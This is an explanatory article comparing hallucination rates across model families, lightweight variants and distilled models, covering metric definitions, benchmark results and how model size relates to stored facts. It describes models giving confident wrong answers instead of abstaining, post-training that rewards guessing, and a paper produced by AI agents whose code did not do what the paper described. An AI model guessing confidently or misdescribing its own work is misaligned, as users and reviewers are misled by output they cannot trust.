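# Why hallucination rates differ between AI model families and distilled models

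## What does a hallucination rate measure?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Much of what they write is true, but some of it is false and reads just as smoothly. When a model presents a false statement as fact, researchers call the statement a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

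Models differ a great deal in how often they hallucinate. Rates vary between companies, between the large and small models that one company sells, and between models of similar size that were trained differently. To compare models, testers summarize thousands of answers as a single percentage, usually called the "hallucination rate". But the same set of answers can yield several quite different percentages.

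### How a model comes to hold facts

A model holds its knowledge in its parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that turn the words so far into a probability for each possible next word. It has no list of facts inside, so it "has" the capital of Saudi Arabia only in the sense that its parameters give "Riyadh" a high probability after the words "The capital of Saudi Arabia is". When a fact is missing, the model still has a probability for every word, so it can always produce a date or a name of the right kind, where a database would return an empty result. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) calls facts that a model recalls from its parameters "parametric". Closed-book questions test for these facts by requiring the model to answer from memory, without documents or web search.

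Developers first set a model's parameters in pretraining. They have the model predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, and adjust the parameters slightly each time to make the real next token more likely. Most of a model's facts come from this stage, but it learns some more reliably than others. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, contrasts spelling with a pet's birthday. A model can learn spelling from patterns that appear in any large text, but it can learn the birthday only from text that states it, because nothing else predicts the date.

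Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example questions with the answers they want. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers also use reinforcement learning to make reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant, and it strongly influences whether the assistant will abstain, meaning decline a question because it lacks the information to answer, as distinct from refusing a harmful request. Post-training can also encourage guessing if the scoring gives no credit for "I don't know".

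Vendors sell models in families, with several models under one name. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists a fast model and a reasoning model, a "mini" version of each, and an even smaller "nano" version of the reasoning model. The minis and the nano are lightweight variants, which are smaller or cheaper models that a vendor offers alongside its flagship. Google's Flash and Anthropic's Haiku are other examples. A lightweight variant is not necessarily a smaller copy of the flagship. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, noted that GPT-5's knowledge ran to the end of September 2024, while GPT-5 mini's and nano's ended four months earlier.

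In distillation, developers train a small student model to imitate a larger teacher model. Output distillation trains the student on text that the teacher wrote, typically answers to many prompts, much as it would be trained on text by people. Soft-label distillation trains the student to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to all possible next tokens. Suppose a teacher is completing a sentence about where an obscure composer died, and gives "Vienna" a probability of 60% and "Prague" 30%. If the teacher writes the sentence out, it will name one city with no sign of doubt, and a student trained on that sentence gets no information about the other city. Training on the probabilities instead passes on some of the teacher's uncertainty. Anyone who can query a teacher can collect its text, but matching its probabilities usually requires having the teacher model itself.

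### Four outcomes and five numbers

A response to a closed-book question with a short answer can be correct, partly correct, incorrect or an abstention. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which presents a 6,000-question test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, illustrates these grades with a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct because it is accurate but too coarse, and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model isn't certain without checking a reliable source is an abstention. Other tests use fewer grades. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, which has three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted.

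Another language model usually does the marking, following instructions that must cover ambiguous replies. One SimpleQA example asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. A reply that correctly names Wout Weghorst, but adds that van Dijk probably scored too, though the model isn't totally sure, is marked incorrect because the addition contradicts the right answer, even with the hedge. Under the grading instructions of Jackson and colleagues, a somewhat similar reply, which disclaims any knowledge of who devised a certain thought experiment and then suggests two names, counts as an abstention. A model that hedges a lot could therefore be marked wrong more often under SimpleQA's instructions than under theirs.

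In a test of *N* questions, *c* is the number of correct answers, *p* the number partly correct, *w* the number wrong and *a* the number of abstentions, so *N* = *c* + *p* + *w* + *a*. The five figures below are calculated from these counts.

- Accuracy = *c* / *N*
- Error share = *w* / *N*
- Hallucination rate = *w* / (*p* + *w* + *a*)
- Wrong answers as a share of attempts = *w* / (*c* + *w*), on tests without a "partly correct" grade
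- Net score = 100 × (*c* − *w*) / *N*

The hallucination rate is the number of questions a model answered wrongly divided by the number it failed to answer fully correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 revision of the test, keeps this fraction and describes it as wrong answers given where the model should have admitted to not knowing. That description is a little generous, because a lucky guess counts as correct and the question drops out of the denominator even though the model didn't know the answer.

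Error share and hallucination rate are easy to confuse, and a one-line identity connects them. Multiply and divide the error share by the number of questions that the model failed to get right:

*w* / *N* = [(*p* + *w* + *a*) / *N*] × [*w* / (*p* + *w* + *a*)]

The first bracket is the share of questions without a correct answer, which is one minus accuracy. The second is the hallucination rate. So:

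error share = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

The first factor depends mostly on what the model knows, and the second mostly on what it does when it doesn't know. A vendor can lower the error share by working on either. The two overlap somewhat, since a model that abstains more also gives up some guesses that would have been right, which lowers its accuracy. But they are separate enough for the split to be useful, and neither is enough by itself. Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which got 38.2% of SimpleQA right, and GPT-4o-mini, which got 8.6%. Both abstained on about 1% of questions. Their hallucination rates were nearly identical, at 98% and 99%, because a model that almost always answers scores close to 100% whatever it knows, but their error shares were 61% and 91%.

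### Two models with nearly the same accuracy

SimpleQA results that OpenAI published in September 2025 show the opposite case, in which knowledge stays roughly constant and behaviour changes. They compare o4-mini, a small reasoning model, with its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, both without web access. Newer models have since replaced both, but the arithmetic still applies. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the rest follow from the formulas.

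| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (accuracy) | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong (error share) | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Hallucination rate | 75/76 = 99% | 26/78 = 33% |
| Wrong share of attempts | 75/99 = 76% | 26/48 = 54% |
| Net score | −51 | −4 |

On a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy, o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini by two points, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. A model's error rate is the share of questions it didn't answer correctly, including those it left unanswered, multiplied by its hallucination rate. This is 0.76 × 0.987 = 0.75 for o4-mini and 0.78 × 0.333 = 0.26 for gpt-5-thinking-mini. If the newer model had kept o4-mini's hallucination rate, it would have got 77% of the questions wrong, slightly more than o4-mini did. The whole improvement came from its lower hallucination rate, because it declined to answer about half the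 questions, while o4-mini answered almost all of them.

The hallucination rate describes what happens when a model fails to answer correctly, so the 33% doesn't mean that a third of gpt-5-thinking-mini's answers are wrong. When the model did answer, it was wrong more often than right, 26 times against 22. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs the share of attempted answers that are wrong.

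The net score is meant to combine correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers into one number, building on a scheme from Wei and colleagues. A correct answer scores one point, an abstention scores zero, and a wrong answer loses *k* points. If a model has probability *q* of being right, answering scores *q* − *k*(1 − *q*) on average, which is positive only when *q* exceeds *k* / (1 + *k*). With *k* = 1, the value that Jackson and colleagues chose, guessing raises the expected score when *q* is above 50%. With *k* = 9, the threshold is 90%, and none of the models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2024 would have had a positive total.

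A program that abstained from every question would get a net score of exactly 0, which Jackson and colleagues concede would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in their original test. No real model came close to abstaining from every question (the one that abstained most still attempted 42% of them), but a net score is hard to interpret without the model's accuracy.

How often a model abstains also depends on the tester's instructions. Before each question, Jackson and colleagues told every model that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. Their rates apply to models given that instruction, and the same models might guess more often without it.

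### One name, several fractions

Publishers disagree about which of these numbers to call the hallucination rate. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) uses the term for the error share, which is wrong answers divided by all questions. If the accuracy is also reported, the error share can be converted to the hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis uses. The card gives gpt-oss-120b an accuracy of 16.8% on SimpleQA and a "hallucination rate" of 78.2%. Dividing 78.2 by 83.2, the percentage of questions the model didn't get right, gives a converted rate of 94%.

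*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark led by researchers at Meta, instead divides wrong answers by the number of questions the model attempted. This choice can reverse a ranking. Of two 2024 models tested on its short questions drawn from Wikipedia, GPT-4o had the lower rate, at 45% against 56% for Claude 3 Sonnet. But Claude 3 Sonnet declined to answer 57% of the questions, while GPT-4o declined only 4%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers were 24% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 43% for GPT-4o. As a share of the questions each model did not answer correctly, they were 30% and 91%.

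Bang and colleagues also define hallucination differently, as output that conflicts with the model's training data or with the text it was given, whether or not the output is false. For example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 might answer "Tokyo" when asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held. That answer is out of date but consistent with the training data, so it isn't a hallucination by their definition, although it is one in the plain sense of a false statement that the model presents as fact.

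Longer replies need yet another fraction, because a single reply can contain dozens of claims. The GPT-5 card uses "hallucination rate" for two different measures in one section. The first is the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA, which was 40% for gpt-5-thinking and 46% for its predecessor o3, a relative drop of 13%. The second is the percentage of factual claims that contain a minor or major error in replies to prompts typical of ordinary ChatGPT use. gpt-5-thinking's rate was 65% lower than o3's by this measure. The change in definition explains only part of the difference between the two drops, because the second test also used different prompts and let the models search the web.

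All of this concerns whether a statement is true of the world. A separate group of tests gives the model a document and checks whether the output is faithful to it. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), calls the first property factuality and the second faithfulness. A model that calls Dammam the capital of Saudi Arabia makes a factuality error. If a passage credits the Mona Lisa to Leonardo and the model reports that the passage dates it to the 17th century, the model makes a faithfulness error. A model needs hardly any stored facts to avoid faithfulness errors, because the information it needs is in the document.

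The best-known faithfulness ranking comes from Vectara, a company that sells hallucination-detection software. Vectara has each model summarise several thousand articles and scores each summary from 0 to 1 with its own detector. The published hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries that score below 0.5. Articles that the model declines to summarise are excluded. A Vectara rate of 10% therefore means something almost entirely different from an AA-Omniscience rate of 10%.

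Models that are better at closed-book questions are not reliably better at answering from a document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on both closed-book questions and long answers based on a document. OpenAI's o3 scored 57% on the closed-book questions and 36% on the document task. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with reasoning mode on, scored 29% and 62%.

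## How far apart are the vendors when models answer from memory?

AA-Omniscience, the test behind several of the definitions above, is useful for comparing vendors because Artificial Analysis keeps running it on new models. Jackson and colleagues spread the original 6,000 questions over 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science (which includes engineering and mathematics). These domains account for 44% of US wages, and people increasingly use language models for work in them. One software engineering question is what type of JavaScript error results from using the delete operator on "super.prop".

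A program built on a language model wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the faulty ones. An early draft of a law question asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases did, so the program narrowed the question to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed, because someone could know Python thoroughly without knowing the date.

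Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, and they tested them on models from many vendors to make sure they were hard enough. The hallucination rates below therefore apply to hard questions. The same models might compare differently on easier ones, and Jackson and colleagues warn against assuming that their groupings of models would carry over.

Each model gets each question once, with instructions to answer only if it is confident, so a model that guesses is not following them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash marks the answers. Jackson and colleagues chose it over three other graders, including GPT-5, because its marks agreed most closely with those of human markers.

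### The first results

When Jackson and colleagues published the first results in November 2025, xAI's Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%. GPT-5 was on its "high" setting, which lets the model reason at length before it answers. Grok 4 had a hallucination rate of 64%, and GPT-5 had a rate of 81%. As a share of all questions, Grok 4 gave wrong answers to 39% and GPT-5 to 49%. Since the two models knew about equally much, this difference came entirely from how readily they guessed.

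Claude 4.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight variant, got only 16% of the questions right but had the lowest hallucination rate of any model, at 26%. Two other Anthropic models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus, had the next lowest rate, at 48%. The three most accurate models came from xAI, OpenAI and Google. A reader could reasonably have concluded from these results that caution was an Anthropic trait, and Jackson and colleagues credited Anthropic's lead on the net score to its low hallucination rates.

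Even the best models weren't very reliable. Only three of the 36 gave more right answers than wrong ones, and the top model, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8. The leader varied by subject, with Claude 4.1 Opus doing best in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

### Separating knowledge from guessing

GPT-5 knew much more than Claude 4.5 Haiku and still gave more than twice as many wrong answers. The identity from the previous section makes it possible to say how much each factor contributed. With *u* for one minus accuracy and *h* for the hallucination rate, the error shares (*u* × *h*) are:

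- GPT-5: 0.61 × 0.81 = 49.4%
- Claude 4.5 Haiku: 0.84 × 0.26 = 21.8%

The 27.6-point gap between Haiku's and GPT-5's error shares can be split by changing one factor at a time, starting from Haiku. If Haiku kept its own knowledge but guessed as readily as GPT-5, its error share would rise by 46.2 points to 0.84 × 0.81 = 68.0%. Giving it GPT-5's knowledge as well would then lower its error share by 18.6 points.

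The order of the steps affects the answer, though. If Haiku gets GPT-5's knowledge first, its error share falls by 6.0 points, and the change in guessing then adds 33.6. There is no good reason to prefer one order, so the usual solution is to average them. That is the same as using this formula:

difference in error share = (average *u* × difference in *h*) + (average *h* × difference in *u*)

These numbers give 0.725 × 55 = +39.9 points for readiness to guess and 0.535 × (−23) = −12.3 points for knowledge, for a total of 27.6 points. On knowledge alone, GPT-5 would have made fewer errors than Haiku, but its readiness to guess had an effect about three times as large in the opposite direction.

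This is only an accounting calculation. If Anthropic retrained Haiku to guess as often as GPT-5, some of the new guesses would be right, so its error share would rise by less than the calculation implies. For the same reason, 16% probably understates what Haiku knows. Neither effect is nearly large enough to reverse the result. The launch announcement gives Haiku's rate as 28% in one place, but using that figure would lower the guessing component by only 1.5 percentage points.

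### The revised test and the newest models

Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the test with version 1.1 in late October. It removed questions that it had already published or that had become too easy, revised those that were ambiguous or wrong, and added new ones. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's description of its methods, lists 3,000 questions for the new version, half the original number. Models' net scores fell by two points on average.

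By 1 November 2026, the gap between vendors had become much larger, and Google's models were among the most cautious. A results page from that date lists the lowest hallucination rates as 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+, from the Canadian company Cohere. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%.

Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, up from 4% for Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and its results page. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, an article on the news site Auton AI News, attributes the 4.2% figure to Artificial Analysis. Voss most likely used Argon's rate for Carbon.

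Of the two Google models, Carbon has the higher hallucination rate but is arguably the better model. Its accuracy is 58%, against 48% for Argon. The identity gives error shares of 4.6% for Carbon and 2.1% for Argon, so in every hundred questions Carbon gets ten more right and about two and a half more wrong. Carbon is the better choice unless a wrong answer does roughly four times as much harm as a right answer does good. That could well be the case in medicine or law, but probably isn't for casual trivia questions.

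OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models guess far more. Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at their highest reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5.5's net score of 48 implies that it got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong, an error share nearly 13 points higher than Carbon's. By the same method as before, its greater readiness to guess adds about 15 points to that gap, and its greater knowledge subtracts about 2.

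OpenAI's next models, released in November, moved further in this direction. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%. GPT-6.2 Astra is still one of the most knowledgeable models, and only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has higher accuracy.

The same model can have different rates on the two versions of the test. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 15% for Argon and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. On the revised questions, Argon's rate fell to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed, at 50%. Faults in the original questions might explain Argon's drop. Argon answered only about 7.5% of them wrongly, so if the answer key was wrong or ambiguous for a few percent of the questions, those could have made up a large part of its wrong answers.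 GPT-6 Astra had many more real errors, so the same faults would have affected its rate less. This is conjecture, but it is a reason to be careful with very low rates, which can depend on a few questions.

The same September results show that models with similar net scores can have very different error rates. Argon scored 42 and GPT-6 Astra 43, but GPT-6 Astra got 63% of the questions right and 19% wrong, while Argon got 50% right and about 8% wrong.

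A low hallucination rate alone isn't much of a recommendation, either. At one point, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis had recorded on the original test was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters. A model can get a rate like that by declining almost every question it can't answer correctly, even if it can answer very few.

### A test of very obscure facts

Artificial Analysis asks models about professional subjects. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models from 27 vendors on facts that range from famous to extremely obscure. Li mainly wanted to estimate a model's parameter count from how much it knows, but the design is also useful for studying guessing.

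The idea came from a question Li had been asking each new model about Hackergame, a hacking contest at the University of Science and Technology of China. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones. A model can't work out these names by reasoning, so it has to invent any it hasn't stored.

The full test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. Li sorted them mainly by how often their subjects appear in Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. GPT-5 wrote most of the questions in the two easiest tiers. About 82% of the questions it proposed belonged in those tiers, even when Li asked for harder ones, because a model can't write a question about a fact it doesn't have.

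Li drew on outside records for the harder tiers. Many questions come from Wikidata, a public database, and ask for facts such as the founding year of a museum or sports club. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's research area and one piece of evidence, such as a paper title. Requiring evidence catches bluffing because a made-up title won't match the researcher's publication record, whereas a guess like "operating systems" might be right by luck. Li then filtered out ambiguous questions and people with common names, which left 1,311 questions.

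In the hardest tier, almost no model knows the answers. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters can't reliably identify a researcher whose work has only 10 to 50 citations. When *u* is close to 1 for every model, the error share nearly equals the hallucination rate, and differences between models mostly reflect how they behave rather than how much they know.

That difference was very large on the hardest tiers, and Li calls it a "vendor signature". Small models from Google's freely downloadable Gemma family hallucinated at rates of 89–97%, while Anthropic's Claude models averaged 11%. These figures fit the November 2025 results, in which Anthropic's models were the cautious ones.

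The OpenAI results don't fit a vendor signature. GPT-4.1 had a rate of 98–99%, while GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano had rates of 3–4%. This gap is wider than the one between Gemma and Claude, even though OpenAI released the models four months apart, in April and August 2025.

Li's main score is the share of questions a model answers correctly, with no penalty for wrong answers. A model that often declines to answer can therefore appear to know less than it does. Li estimates that declining can hide tens of percentage points of accuracy, and treats the results for heavily safety-tuned models as lower bounds on what they know.

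### Vendors or generations?

On the original AA-Omniscience questions, vendors' hallucination rates weren't stable from one release to the next, which suggests they aren't a vendor trait.

Google's models changed the most, going from almost always guessing to rarely guessing in less than a year, with hardly any change in accuracy. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, which came out just after the test's launch. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* noted that the model still ranked first on net score because its accuracy was 14 points higher than Grok 4's. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an accuracy of 55% and a net score of 33, which together imply a hallucination rate of about 50%. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 15%.

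OpenAI's hallucination rate rose slightly before it fell. In April 2026, Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard showed GPT-5.5 with an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20, which imply a hallucination rate of about 86%, slightly worse than GPT-5's. The rate fell to 51% with GPT-6 Astra in September. xAI's rate fell from 64% for Grok 4 to 17% for one version of Grok 4.20 by April.

Anthropic, by contrast, had the three most cautious models in November 2025, but by September 2026 its leading model guessed more readily than OpenAI's or Google's. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured hallucination rates of 63.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, which attempted 93.4% of the questions.

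The decomposition can also compare an older model with a newer one from the same vendor. The table's figures are in percentage points, calculated from the accuracies and hallucination rates above for the original questions. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% and a hallucination rate of 48%.

| | Error share, older model | Error share, newer model | Change due to guessing | Change due to knowledge |
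|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon | 40 | 8 | −35 | +2 |
| OpenAI: GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 19 | −15 | −16 |
| Anthropic: Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude Fable 5.1 | 31 | 24 | +12 | −19 |

All three vendors reduced their error shares, but in different ways. Google's models stopped guessing but showed no gain in knowledge on this test. OpenAI's improvement came about equally from greater knowledge and less guessing. Anthropic had the largest gain in knowledge, but increased guessing by its newer model cancelled more than half of the benefit.

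The Fable scores in the Anthropic row describe a system of two models. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic's safety system could pass flagged questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8% of tasks across all of Artificial Analysis's main tests, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. The listing for Fable 5.1 has a similar "fallback" label. The fallback was used in too few tasks to explain a hallucination rate above 70%.

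The choice of vendor still matters at any given moment. *Bigger models are not the way*, a June 2026 post on the personal blog arrowtsx.dev, quoted AA-Omniscience hallucination rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 28% for GLM-5.2, both large Chinese models that anyone can download. Its figure for GPT-5.5, 86%, matches the one implied by the April leaderboard, which is some reason to trust the others.

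Models that a vendor releases around the same time also tend to have similar hallucination rates. On the original questions, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had rates of 51% and 54%. On the revised questions, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were four points apart, and the two Gemini 4 models were seven apart. Knowing the vendor is much less helpful for predicting the rates of models released a few months apart. One would expect this pattern if the rate depends mainly on post-training choices, which a vendor can apply to several models at once and change for the next release. The leaderboards can't prove this, because vendors also change model size, training data and reasoning methods between releases.

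Hallucination rates may vary even within a single generation of models. GPT-5 had a rate of 81% on AA-Omniscience, while GPT-5 mini and nano had rates of 3–4% on Li's hardest questions. Some of that difference must come from the tests, since a model may detect an unfamiliar person more easily than a technical detail it has not retained.

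## How much of the gap does model size explain?

Model size could affect the error share in two ways. A larger model may have learned more facts, so it has to guess on fewer questions. It may also be better at detecting when it lacks an answer, and so abstain more often. The evidence is strong for the first effect but weak for the second, and two models of the same size can differ greatly in how readily they guess.

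### Why facts take up room

A model has to store any fact that it can't work out from others, such as the year the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded. Li estimates that a founding year takes about 9 bits to store. If the year lies between 1500 and 2025, there are roughly 500 possibilities, and picking one takes about nine yes-or-no choices.

Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) measured how many bits of information a model can store in *Physics of Language Models*. (Bojie Li, who wrote the obscure-facts test, is a different person.) They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and wrote these up as short biographies. They trained models from scratch on only these biographies, then used how accurately each model predicted the attributes to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

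The biographies also named the city where each person worked, which was always the city where their employer had its headquarters. Because the employer determines the city, this sixth attribute takes almost no extra capacity to store. The other five take about 47 bits per person, including 16 for the birth date, which had 67,200 possible values.

With enough training, models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, 23 or 24 parameters hold one person's attributes, and a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain together. Morris and colleagues later estimated 3.6 bits per parameter, so the usual range is 2 to 4.

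Mistral 7B scored only 7% on the fifth of Li's seven tiers, although a 7-billion-parameter model should have room for all of Wikipedia. This is probably because of its training text. The models in the biography experiment reached 2 bits per parameter only after training on each fact about 1,000 times. When they trained on each fact 100 times, they stored half as much. They also had no other text to learn from. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven parts of junk text for every part of useful text, capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Starting each useful passage with a special marker, much as a web page starts with its site's name, reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

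Real training text contains a lot of junk, and most facts appear in it only rarely (the "long tail"). Whether a model learns a fact depends on how often that particular fact appears, which may have little to do with how famous its subject is. For the most prominent subjects in one of Li's comparisons, models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding year only 47%. Thousands of documents may mention a well-known bridge without saying when it opened. This explanation is an inference, because Li didn't count mentions directly. But for 78 questions with available page-view figures, a subject's Wikipedia traffic correlated strongly with how many models knew the answer (*r* = 0.77).

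### From parameters to accuracy

To see how knowledge grows with size, Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 models whose parameter counts are public, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion. With *N* as the number of parameters in billions, the line is:

accuracy ≈ 24.2% + 15.9% × log₁₀ *N*

A model ten times larger gets about 15.9 percentage points more of the questions right. The fitted line predicts 37.6% for a model with 7 billion parameters, which is what Mistral 7B scored. For a model with 671 billion, it predicts 69.1%, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 68.8%.

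Most models aren't that close, but the fit is good overall. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.91). This somewhat overstates the relationship, because Li left out models that declined to answer extremely often or that post-training had damaged. In a separate analysis of 100 open models, size alone accounted for 81%. Some models also fall far from the line. Tencent's Hunyuan A13B, with 80 billion parameters, scored 33% without reasoning, where the line predicts 54%. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion, scored 75%, where the line predicts 63%.

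"Size" is ambiguous for the many large models that use a design called mixture of experts. Such a model contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters it uses for any one token, its active parameters, may be a small fraction of the total. In Li's data, total parameters predicted accuracy better than active ones did, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41, which makes sense if facts are spread over all the experts. Allen-Zhu and Li found something similar in a controlled setting. Their model with 32 experts used under 9% of its parameters at a time, yet an ordinary model with the same total stored only 1.3 times as much.

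The gap between 0.67 and 0.41 probably overstates the difference. In *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) pointed out that most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters. Such a narrow range lowers R² almost automatically. Using an earlier version of Li's data, they found that the typical error in predicting a model's size was only about 13% larger for active parameters.

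Li also tested whether models of a fixed size improve over time. The densing law, an empirical rule, holds that models' ability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If it applied to facts, a model of fixed size should gain about 1.3 points of accuracy per month on Li's test. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the estimated gain was 0.13 points per month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33). On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that depends heavily on reasoning, models of fixed size gained about 2 points per month. A new small model can therefore match an old large one on reasoning tests and still recall far fewer facts.

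There may still be a gain, even though none was detected. The upper end of the interval is 0.33 points per month, or about 4 points a year, which is nearly as much as a model would gain from doubling in size. When Li removed the six smallest models, the estimate rose to 0.2 points per month and came close to statistical significance. But even 0.33 points per month is far below what the densing law predicts.

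### What an outside check changed

The first version of Li's paper had serious problems. It estimated that GPT-5.5 has about 9.7 trillion parameters, and the estimate circulated on Twitter. Sturb and LawrenceC reran the code and found that it didn't do what the paper described.

That version subtracted a point for every wrong answer, so a model that guessed a lot could score below zero on a hard tier. Contrary to the paper's description, the code replaced negative tier scores with zero. This mostly helped small models, which know less and guess more, and their higher scores flattened the line relating score to model size. Li estimated the sizes of closed models by extending this line, and on a flatter line the same score corresponds to a much larger model.

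Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, many because two researchers shared a name. Fixing both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion. They have little confidence in that number either, and take the size of the change as evidence that the method is too sensitive to such choices.

Li accepted the criticism and explained that AI agents had generated the paper, code and data in about four days and that nobody else had reviewed them. The results above come from the revised version, which drops 89 of the questions and the penalty for wrong answers. It now estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

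Li's size estimates depend on the penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, the method puts GPT-4.1 at 2.2 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.54 trillion. With a one-point penalty, and negative tier scores still set to zero, both come out at 1.2 trillion. GPT-4.1 almost always guesses and Claude Opus 4.7 often declines, so which of them appears to know more depends on the scoring rule. A size estimate based on a single score can't separate knowledge from guessing.

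The link between size and accuracy in open models is on firmer ground than the estimates for closed ones, because it doesn't require extending the line to models of unknown size. Sturb and LawrenceC consider the basic idea sound, and the lack of improvement over time survived every variation they tried. But several weaknesses remain:

- The 90% prediction interval spans a factor of about 3.2 in each direction, so a model that the method puts at 300 billion parameters could plausibly have 100 billion or nearly a trillion.
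- Hardly any of the open models have more than a trillion parameters, so the top of the line rests on very little data.
- Six "landmark" models decided the difficulty of each question, and their own scores are inflated as a result. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 94% on the sixth tier, which consists of questions that Li put there because it had answered them correctly.

The landmarks raise another concern, which Li discusses less. Li discarded any question that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong, reasoning that such questions are usually ambiguous. This removed about 15% of the candidates. Li may well be right about the ambiguity, but the filter also removes evidence that size doesn't matter, so some of the neatness of the line comes from how Li chose the questions. SimpleQA had no such filter, and Li still found an R² of 0.90 between size and published scores. Only ten open models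 had scores to compare, but the result makes it unlikely that the relationship is mainly an artefact of the filter.

### Recognising a subject and recalling its details

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined what kind of knowledge smaller models lack. It asked 25 models for overviews of about 200 words on random subjects from Wikidata, each to include three particular facts. For Robin Williams, these were his occupation, place of birth and children. An automated checker first compared each answer with a description of the subject. A mismatch suggested that the model had failed to recognise the subject at all. If the two matched, the checker looked for the three facts and counted each missing or wrong one as an error of detail.

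Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters failed to recognise the subject in 54.75% of the answers they attempted, compared with 11.91% for large proprietary models. The gap in errors of detail was much smaller, at about 51.5% versus 27%. This fits Li's finding about names and founding years, since a model needs fewer documents to learn roughly who someone was than to learn where they were born. Large models' mistakes are therefore also harder to spot. About 40% of the more capable models' answers contained exactly one wrong or missing fact in an otherwise accurate description.

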